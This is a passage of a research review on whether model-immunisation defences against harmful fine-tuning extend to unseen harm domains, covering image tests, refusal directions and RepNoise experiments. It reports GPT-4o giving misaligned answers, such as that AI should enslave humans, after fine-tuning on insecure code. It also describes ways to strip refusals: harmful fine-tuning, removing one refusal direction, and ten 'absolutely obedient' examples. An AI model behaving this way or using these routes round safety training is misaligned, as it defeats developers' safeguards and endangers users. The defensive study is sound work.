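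Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, re-tested IMMA and three newer methods. For art styles, they measured how closely a fine-tuned model's pictures resembled the artist's. If an undefended model reaches similarity a and an immunised one reaches b after the same attack, the protection score is

100·(a − b)/a.

A score of 0 means no protection, and a negative score means that the immunised model learned the style better. IMMA's protection was modest to begin with, averaging 20.0 over five artists when the pictures and captions matched the defence. Li and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. The average fell to 13.3 when they took the training pictures from a different image generator, and to 9.1 when they kept the pictures but described the style without naming the artist. CLAMP, a 2026 method built to withstand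 long fine-tuning, kept a larger share of its protection, with its average falling from 29.5 to 21.3 with new pictures and to 23.6 with new captions.

Even these shifts are small, because the attacker was still targeting the same artist's style. For image classifiers, changing the source of the pictures did more damage, removing most or all of the protection even though the defence had covered every class. Li and colleagues used synthetic pictures of the forbidden classes to train a defence that slows down learning of a forbidden task, then attacked it with real photographs of the same classes. With synthetic pictures instead of real photographs in the defence, the score fell from 21.0 to 6.7 on one set of cars, from 35.6 to 6.5 on another, and from 5.6 to −5.0 on flowers.

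More variety in the defence didn't help much either. When Li and colleagues immunised IMMA models with five captions per artist instead of one, the average score against the new descriptions went from 9.1 to 8.8. But all five captions contained the artist's name, so the immunisation still didn't cover descriptions without it. MIMA, which immunises against several artists at once, averaged 20.8 against matching attacks and 8.2 against descriptions without names.

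The name matters because immunisation changed the weights of the layers that process the caption, amplifying the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times. It also amplified other artists' names 11 to 15 times, while random directions hardly changed. The change in the weights therefore spread somewhat to neighbouring concepts, but only an attack on one of the other artists would show whether the protection spread too.

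Li and colleagues' threat model doesn't call for such an attack, because their attacker pursues the same capability the defender set out to block. Testing unseen concepts would mean immunising a model against four of the artists and then fine-tuning it on the fifth. Developers of these defences may have little reason to run this test. *GIFT* aims to keep safe concepts intact, and Li and colleagues require an immunised model to remain adaptable to tasks unrelated to the forbidden one. By those standards, making Monet harder to learn would count as a side effect of immunising against Van Gogh. The developer of a language model would welcome protection that spread in this way from one kind of harm to another, as long as it didn't impede harmless tasks.

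## How do harmful domains in language differ from image domains?

In the image tests, a domain was a collection of pictures, and the model could answer only with a label from a short list. Nine of the eleven works in Hong and colleagues' survey assume that the allowed and forbidden domains use the same labels. A model fails on such a domain by picking the wrong label, and the accuracy of random guessing is easy to calculate.

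A language model answers in open-ended text, so it can fail at a harmful task by refusing, writing gibberish, giving instructions that don't work or answering a more innocent question than the one in the prompt. A classifier or judge has to rate how harmful each answer is, and there is no chance level to subtract from the score.

Open-ended text also makes a defence harder to design. SOPHON could train an image classifier to give all labels the same probability on forbidden pictures. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a harmful answer consists mostly of tokens that also appear in harmless answers. A warning not to mix bleach with ammonia uses nearly the same words as instructions for mixing them. A defence can make those words improbable in the instructions without damaging the warning only if the model can distinguish the two contexts.

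### Style, meaning and the defender's judgement

Style was enough to tell the image domains apart, but in language a harmful request and a harmless one can have the same style and nearly the same words. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote matched pairs of this kind in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless prompt is the same request for heirloom tomatoes. In another, the requested program either deletes the files on a machine or backs them up.

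Alarming words also appear in innocent requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 refusing to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary trade in financial options. A defence that relied on surface features would presumably make similar mistakes, and it would miss harmful requests that are politely worded.

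An image belongs to the MNIST domain if it comes from that dataset, but deciding whether text belongs to a harmful domain takes judgment. Rosati and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the defender, and acknowledge that any definition may give more weight to harm against some groups than to harm against others. Park and colleagues' prompts follow CatQA, a collection of harmful questions with 11 categories and five subcategories in each. The list includes human trafficking and ransomware, but also lobbying, retirement planning and adult-themed humour, which are legal and which many developers would want a model to help with. Defenders who define harm differently would therefore try to block different domains.

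Cases are hardest when harmful and legitimate work need the same knowledge. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) mentions a drug-discovery system that somebody could use to design neurotoxins. Similarly, a security tester and a criminal look for the same flaws in software, and vaccine research requires a detailed understanding of dangerous viruses. The digit domains also shared knowledge, but the style of a picture showed which domain it came from, whereas a chemistry question may contain no sign of what the asker intends.

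### What the harm collections contain

Most experiments take their harmful data from a few public collections, so in practice the contents of those collections determine what counts as an unseen domain.

| Collection | Contents | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Over 300,000 question-answer pairs with human safety labels | 14 harm categories |
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful instructions, without answers | 11 harm categories, 30 instructions each |
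| RealToxicityPrompts | About 100,000 sentence openings from the web, with toxicity scores | None by subject |
| WMDP | 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |

BeaverTails and HEx-PHI overlap a good deal, so few subjects in HEx-PHI would be new to a model immunised on BeaverTails. HEx-PHI has essentially the same 11 categories as CatQA, and BeaverTails covers many of the same subjects but groups them differently. Self-harm is a separate category in BeaverTails but part of physical harm in CatQA. Animal abuse appears only in BeaverTails, while malware has a category in CatQA and HEx-PHI but not in BeaverTails.

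Categories also overlap within a collection. CatQA lists investment scams under economic harm and scamming under fraud, and it lists weapons under both illegal activity and physical harm. In BeaverTails, a question-answer pair can belong to several categories. An experimenter who leaves out the terrorism pairs may still be immunising the model on questions about weapons, because those also appear in the drugs and weapons category. To test an unseen subject properly, the experimenter therefore has to search the remaining data for it.

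RealToxicityPrompts uses a different task, in which the model continues a sentence and a classifier rates how toxic the continuation is. It most resembles the hate-speech categories in the other collections, but it contains no requests for instructions.

WMDP measures a model's knowledge, whereas HEx-PHI measures its compliance with harmful instructions. A model may answer most WMDP questions correctly and refuse every HEx-PHI instruction, or comply with every instruction but have no useful knowledge. WMDP questions have four options, so this is one language test with a chance level (25%), and its scores can be compared with chance in the same way as accuracy on the digits.

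### Two early tests on text

Zeng and Lu extended non-transferable learning to text and kept the fixed labels of the image tests. They used MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They divided the data into five genres: articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. They used each genre in turn as the allowed domain and each of the others as the forbidden one.

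After ordinary training on one genre, BERT scored between 71.6% and 80.4% on the others. With the barrier, it scored between 32.6% and 40.0%, where guessing would give 33.3%. Averaged over the twenty pairs, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 35.3%, so the barrier removed about 95% of the accuracy above chance. Accuracy on the allowed genre fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. The original image method, which needs labels for the forbidden texts, did about equally well.

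Zeng and Lu add that a protected model tends to give every forbidden text the same label. It seems to detect the genre and then give that label regardless of the question, and the digit models may have done something similar.

Zeng and Lu also trained versions with a secret key that restores access. In one version, the key is an ungrammatical sentence placed before the text ("Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others."), which raises average accuracy on the forbidden genre from 36.0% to 69.7%. In another, the key is a small module with about 0.09% as many parameters as BERT, which raises accuracy from 36.1% to 74.4%. The keys were trained together with the barrier, so they are not attacks, but they show that a model can perform near chance on a domain and still contain most of the ability to handle it.

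In all these tests, only the genre changed, and Zeng and Lu did not attack the model by fine-tuning it on the forbidden texts.

Henderson and colleagues did include such an attack, using *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. They wanted a model to identify professions while resisting training to identify gender. That training stood in for a state's use of software to pick out members of a minority. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a new model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

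Here the harmful and harmless tasks used the same biographies, so the model could not separate them by genre or style. This test therefore resembles the dual-use problem in chemistry or security more than any of the digit tests do, although identifying gender is far simpler than tasks in those fields.

Like the later SOPHON, Henderson and colleagues' method trains the model against simulated attacks, which here are K steps of fine-tuning to identify gender. The model also keeps training to identify professions. Because there are only two gender labels, an attacker can recover the right answers from a model that is always wrong by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker readjust the model's outputs before they calculated how well the attack had worked.

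For an attacker with n examples, they measured

E_n = best performance starting from the released model − best performance starting from a new model.

The defender wants E_n to be zero or negative, which would mean the released model gives the attacker no head start. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings, with up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, and choose the best using the full evaluation set. Henderson and colleagues repeated this search six times.

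With K = 16, the defended model learned to identify gender about as well as a new model, for every amount of data tested. An older method that hides gender in the model's representations, without simulating fine-tuning, made no visible difference after the attack. The model, BERT-tiny, has only about four million parameters, so the result may not hold for models an attacker would want to use.

The attack and immunisation sets contained different examples, but both came from the same collection of biographies and had the same labels. Henderson and colleagues leave tests on new datasets to future work, and they assume that the defender already knows the harmful use and has data for it. They tested further training only on professions, the task used in training the defence, so it is also unclear whether the model can still be trained on other harmless tasks.

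### One mechanism for refusing

Neither text test left a harmful domain out of the defence training, so the argument that protection would spread to unseen domains has to rest on how language models work. A model may use the same mechanism to refuse all kinds of harmful requests. If harmful fine-tuning works by disabling that mechanism, a defence that protects it from fine-tuning on hate speech might also protect it from fine-tuning on fraud.

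Researchers look for such mechanisms in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. They subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, a pattern of change that may correspond to a concept. Adding the direction to the activations is called steering. Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated ones.

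According to Khindkar and Povarova's *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that deleting one direction was enough to stop models from refusing harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues then found separate directions for refusing a request and for judging it harmful. When they asked a model whether a harmless request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

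The refusal directions for different harms were very similar. In Alibaba's Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.89 to those for the other CatQA categories. Khindkar and Povarova also cite work in which steering along any category's refusal direction produced refusals about equally well.

Fine-tuning seems to act mainly on this shared part. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful instructions with compliant answers. It began to accept harmful instructions outside the training data, but its internal harmfulness signal for them hardly changed.

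A shared mechanism also helps the attacker, who can disable it with data from any domain. If a defence only slows down learning from hate speech, an attacker can disable the same mechanism by training the model on fraud. The optimistic argument holds only if the defence protects the mechanism itself, and immunising a model on one domain does not guarantee that.

Some evidence also suggests that refusal involves more than one mechanism. Khindkar and Povarova compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). In Google's Gemma 2, the directions for the two categories had a similarity of only 0.25. Switching off 250 internal features associated with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every question about itself. Switching off 250 features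 associated with questions about the model cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

These tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and in the second case the model mostly deflected the questions. Asking for a system prompt is also not a type of harm in BeaverTails or HEx-PHI. The result therefore does not rule out a common mechanism for those harms, but it shows that a model can have more than one way of refusing.

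### Teaching a missing skill

Disabling a refusal mechanism that harmful domains share does not give a model skills it lacks. Fine-tuning on insults may make a model willing to explain how to produce a rare toxin, but if it never learned the chemistry, the explanation will be wrong until someone trains it on the chemistry too.

The facts in that training have little in common with the facts needed to break into a server. A defence could block each body of knowledge separately, which requires the defender to think of each one in advance. It could instead slow all learning, but it would fail the trainability condition. Dual-use knowledge makes this worse, because much of the chemistry is in ordinary textbooks that people have good reasons to train on.

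Most real attacks probably fall somewhere in between. A model trained on much of the web has learned something about phishing and toxins, so removing its refusals yields partly competent answers, and further training improves them. This improvement is easy to miss in an experiment that measures only whether the model complies.

### Do different harms look alike inside the model?

A defence that recognises harm, instead of protecting refusal, works only if the model represents different harms in a similar way. The strongest evidence that models do this comes from *Death by a Thousand Directions* by Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), who trained a separate linear probe, a simple classifier of activations, for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories. They then calculated how many independent directions were needed to account for 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probe directions. One direction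 was enough in all but one layer of Llama 3.1.

This implies a very high degree of similarity. If n directions have equal length and every pair has similarity c, the share that one direction can account for is

(1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

With n = 55, a share of 95% requires c to be about 0.95. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of only 0.6 to those for the other categories. If the similarity between all 55 subcategories were also 0.6, one direction would account for about 61%.

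The two teams used different models and methods, but Shah and colleagues' design may also exaggerate the similarity. Each of the 55 probes was trained on only ten harmful prompts and on ten harmless prompts that they all shared, so they may have learned what was peculiar to those harmless prompts. The words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", and nine of its top ten words were also in the top ten for data theft at a different layer. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind but 65% on new datasets, where half the prompts were harmful.

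Zhao and colleagues tested whether the differences between categories affect behaviour. They took requests from the hate, harassment and violence category, subtracted a harmfulness direction and asked the model whether the requests could cause harm. The model answered "No" every time when they subtracted either the category's own direction or the one for adult content. It answered "No" only 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning, and 52% of the time with an average over all categories.

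They also built a detector that compares a request's activations with those of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. On harmful texts from a different source, the Qwen2 version classified only 20% to 51% correctly, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the category, such as 50 sexual texts, raised accuracy to between 83% and 95%. The new texts also differed in form, since most weren't clear instructions, so the failure wasn't due to subject alone.

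The Llama 2 version did much better without the extra examples, at 80% to 94%. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Llama 2 represents different harms more similarly. But on another dataset it classified only 35% of safe texts as safe, so it may simply have labelled too many texts harmful.

Park and colleagues' matched pairs give a cleaner comparison, because each harmful prompt has a harmless partner on a similar topic. From 100 pairs per category they calculated a harm direction v_c, and from a mixture of all categories a general one, v_g. They then removed the general part:

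r_c = v_c − (v_c · u)u,

where u is v_g scaled to length 1. The remainder r_c is what distinguishes the category from harm in general.

For some categories, adding r_c to a harmless request made it seem harmful, which shouldn't happen if harm were entirely shared across categories. The effect was strong for hate and adult content in all three models tested. It was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation, and weak or absent for the other five categories, which include fraud and malware. So the models seem to recognise fraud and malware mostly through the general harm signal, while hate and adult content have an additional signal. Hate and adult content may share that additional signal, which would explain why Zhao and colleagues could exchange the directions for these two categories.

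Park and colleagues also found that adding r_c at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers. Together with the similar refusal directions, this suggests that models recognise harms partly by category and then combine the results into a more general signal. A defence that acts on the later stages would have a better chance of covering unseen harms. But all these measurements come from models without tamper-resistant training, and that training might change the representations.

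### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of harmful data can make it behave harmfully in unrelated domains. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone was not responsible.

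An unprotected domain can therefore affect the model's behaviour in protected ones. A developer might immunise a model against training on hate speech, fraud and self-harm, and an attacker could still make it malicious by training it on programming exercises that no harm classifier would flag. Insecure code isn't a category in BeaverTails, and filtering the training data by subject would probably not reveal the attack.

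The spread has limits. Betley and colleagues' model still refused most direct requests for harmful help, unlike models they had trained to comply with them. Its general behaviour changed while most of its refusals remained, so a model could resist one of two changes, a shift in general behaviour or a loss of refusals, without resisting the other. Training on insecure code also can't teach a model chemistry it never knew.

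## Does protection reach harms left out of the defence?

Protection has extended to unseen categories of harm within one dataset but failed on a second dataset of similar questions. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) reported both results in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*. They immunised Llama-2-7b-chat with a defence called RepNoise, then attacked it with harmful data that differed to varying degrees from the immunisation set.

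### How representation noising works

RepNoise is designed to remove the information a model needs to produce harmful answers, so that harmful fine-tuning has to rebuild it. The defender needs both a harmful and a safe answer to every harmful question. In one published pair, the user asks for tips on picking pockets, and one answer provides them while the other is a refusal. The harmful answers came from BeaverTails, and Llama-2-7b-chat generated the safe ones.

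Training lowers the loss

L_safe + β·L_noise − α·log L_harm.

L_safe is the ordinary loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's refusals and is meant to preserve its general ability.

L_harm is the loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises it, which makes those answers less probable. A language model normally turns activations into token probabilities only after its last layer. RepNoise does this with the activations of every layer and averages the losses, so harmful answers have to become improbable throughout the model. L_harm has no upper limit, so the logarithm is used to keep this term from dominating. The gradient of log L_harm is the gradient of L_harm divided by L_harm, so the same gradient of L_harm counts a fifth as much when the loss is 10 as when it is 2.

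L_noise is the MMD between the activations for harmful answers and noise drawn from a normal distribution. RepNoise lowers this MMD to make harmful activations resemble noise, whereas non-transferable learning raises the MMD between two domains to push them apart. If the activations were pure noise, they would contain no information about the text for an attacker's training to use. A theory about how likely training is to reach a given set of weights motivates this term.

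Both harmful terms apply only to the answer, not the question, because the model has to understand a question to refuse it properly. In the main experiments α was 1 and β was 0.001. The paper is inconsistent about which weight belongs to which term, and the formula above follows its published algorithm.

### Results when the defender has the attacker's data

Rosati and colleagues rated answers with a classifier they had trained on BeaverTails. The harmfulness score is the average probability, from 0 to 1, that the classifier gives to the label "harmful". They also had GPT-4o-mini rate some of the answers from 1 to 5, to make the classifier's scores easier to interpret. The original model scored 0.05 with the classifier and 1.23 with GPT-4o-mini. After a successful attack it scored 0.73 and 4.27, and a defended model scored 0.12 and 1.81 after the same attack.

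The main attacks fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails pairs for one epoch. The learning rate was 3, 6 or 8 × 10⁻⁵, called weak, medium and strong below. RepNoise kept the score at or below 0.13 in all six combinations. Training the model on 10,000 more refusals was far less effective, with scores of 0.74 or higher throughout.

These are best-case results because the defender immunised the model on the same examples that the attacker used. The standard is also lenient, since a defence counts as successful in the RepNoise results if it does better than no defence after the same attack. A score of 0.12 exceeds the threshold φ (here 0.05) that Rosati and colleagues suggested in their earlier framework. Still, the judge's ratings suggest that most answers from the defended model stayed harmless.

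The defence needed both the noise term and the harmful-loss term. Without the noise term, it withstood the weak attack with 1,000 pairs, but the model scored 0.71 after the strong attack with 10,000. Without the harmful-loss term, the model scored 0.77 after even the weak attack, compared with 0.47 for a model with no defence.

The side effects on harmless work were small. The defended model scored 45% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 46% for the original, and it learned to turn sentences about video games into structured records just as well. But it fully answered fewer innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb. The share fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because the model gave more partial refusals.

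### Left-out categories

The smallest change of subject between defence and attack was to a new category within BeaverTails. Rosati and colleagues left five of the fourteen categories out of the defence, then attacked with 1,000 pairs from each. They also trained the defence on 5,000 random pairs from the whole dataset and attacked with 5,000 others. Each table cell gives the undefended model's score, then the defended model's.

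| Attack data | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.49 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.12 |
| Toxic | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.76 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.52 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.09 | 0.74 / 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.53 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.00 |
| Random unseen pairs | 0.35 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.74 / 0.10 |

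After the strong attack, the defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14 on the left-out categories, while the undefended model scored between 0.74 and 0.80. Leaving out a category gave almost the same result as leaving out random pairs, but the comparison isn't exact because the attack with random pairs was five times larger.

How impressive this result is depends on how many categories remained in the immunisation set. The description of the experiment suggests that all five categories were left out at once, but it isn't explicit. If they were, the defence had to protect against crime and violence after training on only the other nine. The test was considerably easier if the researchers left out one category at a time, because thirteen remained.

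Even nine categories may cover much of the omitted content, because BeaverTails categories overlap. Terrorism would have stayed in the immunisation set when violence was removed, although many terrorism questions must also concern violence. The overlap would be smaller if the experimenters removed every pair labelled "violence" rather than only those filed mainly under it.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that several other studies used overlapping BeaverTails subsets for defence, attack and evaluation. Its own experiments use newly separated subsets. This doesn't establish that the left-out categories overlapped in the RepNoise test, but it's a reason to check.

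The zeros for sexually explicit material are also hard to interpret, because a low score can come from a refusal or from a broken model. In Rosati and colleagues' tests on other models, very low scores often meant that the output had degenerated into nonsense. One small Qwen model, asked about taking corn from the roadside, replied that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which uses the same classifier, warns that the classifier can also label repetitive or garbled text as harmful, so a broken model can score high too.

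Rosati and colleagues describe the left-out categories as in-distribution, since all the pairs come from BeaverTails. Alpaca-7B wrote all the harmful answers, so a defence could succeed by making that model's style of answer hard to learn.

### A second dataset of harmful questions

HEx-PHI could test this possibility because it covers many of the same subjects with questions from another source. Rosati and colleagues immunised the model on BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it on 100 HEx-PHI questions for 25 epochs. The score reached 0.74, about as high as undefended models reached in the BeaverTails attacks. With batches of 64, the attack would have taken only about 50 steps.

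HEx-PHI contains no answers, so the researchers generated some with the Llama-2 model that their own BeaverTails attack had made harmful, and checked them by hand. Because that model had been trained to imitate BeaverTails, its answers were probably more like the immunisation set than answers from an unrelated source would have been, but the defence still failed.

As a control, the paper reports the same attack with 100 pairs from BeaverTails, which was familiar to the defended model, and the model scored only 0.06. Elsewhere, it reports what appears to be the same BeaverTails attack on the undefended model, whose score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06. The attack was too weak to harm a model with no defence, so its failure against the defended one is not evidence of protection. Comparing it with the attack that used 100 unfamiliar examples, which did remove the protection, therefore doesn't isolate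 the effect of the new dataset.

The missing control is an undefended model trained on the same HEx-PHI questions. That model might have reached 0.74 after a few steps or only after all 50, so we can't tell whether the defence caused any delay. HEx-PHI may be better attack material, but that wouldn't make the defence adequate, because an attacker can choose the better material.

Adding HEx-PHI questions to the defence seemed to solve the problem. After further immunisation on 230 of them, the model scored 0.01 when attacked with the 100 held-out questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise works only when the defence samples come from the same domain as the attack.

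Another possible explanation is stronger training, since the extra immunisation used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the usual one. The score of 0.01 is also lower than the original model's score before any attack, and the paper gives no fluency or trainability results for this version. Extending the defence with 230 more BeaverTails pairs at the same learning rate would have separated the two explanations. If that model had also resisted HEx-PHI, the stronger training would have been responsible rather than the choice of questions.

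The HEx-PHI test changed the source of the questions, their formatting, the source of the answers and some of the subjects, any of which may have broken the defence. The test on left-out categories changed the subject but kept the source and format, and protection held. Together, the two tests suggest that the main weakness is to changes in source and format. If that's right, RepNoise depends heavily on the style of its immunisation set, as the image barriers did, even though harms differ from one another mainly in meaning. This remains a guess, because the two attacks also used different numbers of epochs and different training software.

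### From questions to toxic text, and back

Rosati and colleagues' earlier framework proposed a harder test, in which the defender immunises a model on toxic text and the attacker uses harmful questions. The RepNoise experiments ran this test and its reverse. The toxic data were 351 openings from RealToxicityPrompts with toxic continuations, and attacks using them ran for four epochs. Perspective, an automatic service for rating comments, scored the toxicity of the continuations. The BeaverTails attacks seem to have used 1,000 pairs, judging by the undefended scores.

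| Attack set | Attack strength | No defence | Immunised on toxic text | Immunised on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Before attack | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Toxic text | Weak | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Toxic text | Medium | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Toxic text | Strong | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| BeaverTails | Before attack | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| BeaverTails | Weak | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
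| BeaverTails | Medium | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| BeaverTails | Strong | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

Immunisation on BeaverTails gave almost no protection against training on toxic text. After the weak attack, the immunised model was more toxic than the undefended one, scoring 0.63 against 0.40. It did slightly better than the undefended model after the medium and strong attacks. Before any attack, the immunised model was less toxic, at 0.15 against 0.24, so anyone testing the models only at release would have been misled about which was safer to publish.

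In the other direction, some protection carried over. After the weak BeaverTails attack, a model immunised on toxic text scored 0.05, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Most of this advantage disappeared as the learning rate rose, and after the strong attack the immunised model scored 0.64 and the undefended model 0.74. The protection therefore seems only to delay an attacker, and a slightly more aggressive one can overcome it.

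The two defences differed in more than their data, so the experiment can't show that toxic text teaches a model something more general about harm than questions do. The BeaverTails defence used 10,000 pairs for one epoch with the weight β set to 0.001, while the toxic-text defence used 351 pairs for four epochs with β set to 4. Either the amount of training or the value of β could have produced the partial protection, and nobody has tested this by swapping the settings.

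The weak-attack result, where the defence made the model easier to attack, is equally hard to explain. Training without the harmful-loss term had the same effect, which suggests that pushing activations towards noise can sometimes help an attacker. But each cell in the table comes from a single run, and RepNoise results vary a lot between runs, so 0.63 may partly be bad luck.

Even the successful case in the table is a little odd. After immunisation on toxic text, further training on toxic text lowered toxicity from 0.17 to 0.00. A model that resisted the training should stay near 0.17. The drop to zero could mean the continuations had stopped making sense, which Perspective is not designed to detect.

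Rosati and colleagues do not consider the cross-task failures surprising or a major limitation, because current neural methods generally do worse outside the domain of their training data. They conclude that defenders must collect examples from every domain they want to block. Elsewhere, they say that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with the attacker's, and that this limits the method's usefulness. The second assessment seems closer to the truth, because an attacker can look for a domain the defender missed, whereas an ordinary classifier may never be given much unfamiliar data.

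### Attacks with harmless-looking data

Rosati and colleagues also tested RepNoise against two attacks that use no openly harmful examples and so differ more from its immunisation set, though they list these separately from their tests of generalisation. In one, ten examples train the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The attack raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 4.2 and the defended model's from 1.03 to 3.4. The researchers count this as a successful defence, but 3.4 is much closer to the undefended model's score after the attack than to either model's score before it.

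The other attack used about 52,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The undefended model's score rose from 1.02 to 1.68 and the defended model's from 1.16 to 2.13, so RepNoise made the model slightly more vulnerable. Both final scores are low, and many users would cause such a change by accident. Still, this is a second case in which immunisation on one kind of data increased the damage from an attack using another.

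### Which layers the defence depends on

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's success to the fact that it changes the model's early layers as well as its late ones. To test this, they repeated the immunisation with some of the 32 layers frozen and then attacked the resulting models.

| Layers frozen during immunisation | Weak, 1,000 pairs | Weak, 10,000 pairs | Medium, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
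| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Undefended model | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing the first layers ruined the defence, and freezing the middle ones weakened it. Freezing layers 20 to 31 did no harm, yet freezing only the last layer, which is presumably among them, raised the score to 0.67 in the longer weak attack. This inconsistency is most likely due to variation between runs, so the smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. The effect of freezing the first layers is large and consistent enough to trust despite this variation.

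A deep defence could still cover only a narrow range of harms. If RepNoise had removed the model's general understanding of harm, it would have had a good chance of covering HEx-PHI too. The researchers checked for this understanding by training linear probes to tell from the activations whether a BeaverTails answer was harmful. With the main experiments' settings, the probes were on average only 0.003 less accurate on the defended model than on the original, a difference that could easily be chance. With β at 4, accuracy fell by a clearly significant amount, but that version resisted attacks less well.

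The version that best resisted attack still represented harm nearly as clearly as the original model, even though it made the harmful answers less probable in every layer. This fits the results on unseen data, since training can make one collection of harmful answers less probable without doing the same for harmful answers in general. Attacks didn't add information about harm. They seem to work with what the model already represents, as Zhao and colleagues also found.

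### Seeds, settings and newer models

Almost all these results come from runs with the same random seed, the number that determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Rosati and colleagues tried two other seeds in the same-domain test.

| Attack | Seed 42 (used throughout) | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 1,000 pairs | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Strong, 1,000 pairs | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
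| Strong, 10,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The defence failed against the strongest attack with both new seeds. The paper's text contradicts the last column by describing seed 17 as especially resistant, holding for up to three epochs, so one of the two must be wrong. Either way, the defence fails for at least one seed in three with familiar data.

The results were just as sensitive to the other settings. Doubling the immunisation learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and immunising for two epochs instead of one raised it to 0.78. The researchers found their settings through a broad search, apparently with seed 42, so other seeds might work if the settings were tuned for them.

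This weakens the evidence that protection reaches the left-out categories more than the evidence that it fails on HEx-PHI. The left-out categories got low scores in a run already known to work, and a different seed might have left them unprotected along with everything else. On HEx-PHI, the defence failed even with the favourable seed. Another seed could conceivably do better there, but a developer would need data from the unseen domain to recognise it.

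The attacks were also moderate. With 10,000 familiar pairs, RepNoise failed after two epochs at the strong learning rate, or after one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁴. The one-epoch attack took 26 minutes on average, so two epochs would take under an hour.

RepNoise resisted same-domain attacks on Llama-2-13b-chat and four Qwen 1.5 models, although some of those models began producing gibberish. The tests on left-out categories, HEx-PHI and toxic text all used only Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023. No one seems to have published a repeat of the HEx-PHI or cross-task tests on a newer model. Independent re-tests, such as the one in *Panacea* (2025), have mainly measured how long the protection lasts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes RepNoise as limited to familiar types of harm and nearly useless after small shifts, but this restates the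 2024 findings without new tests.

Some newer defences come with similarly limited claims. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a component that blocks the training signal from harmful examples, but they claim protection only for examples close to those the defender used. They also assume the developer can keep this component out of the attacker's reach, which isn't possible when every weight is public and open to change.

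## What have later defences and independent re-tests shown?

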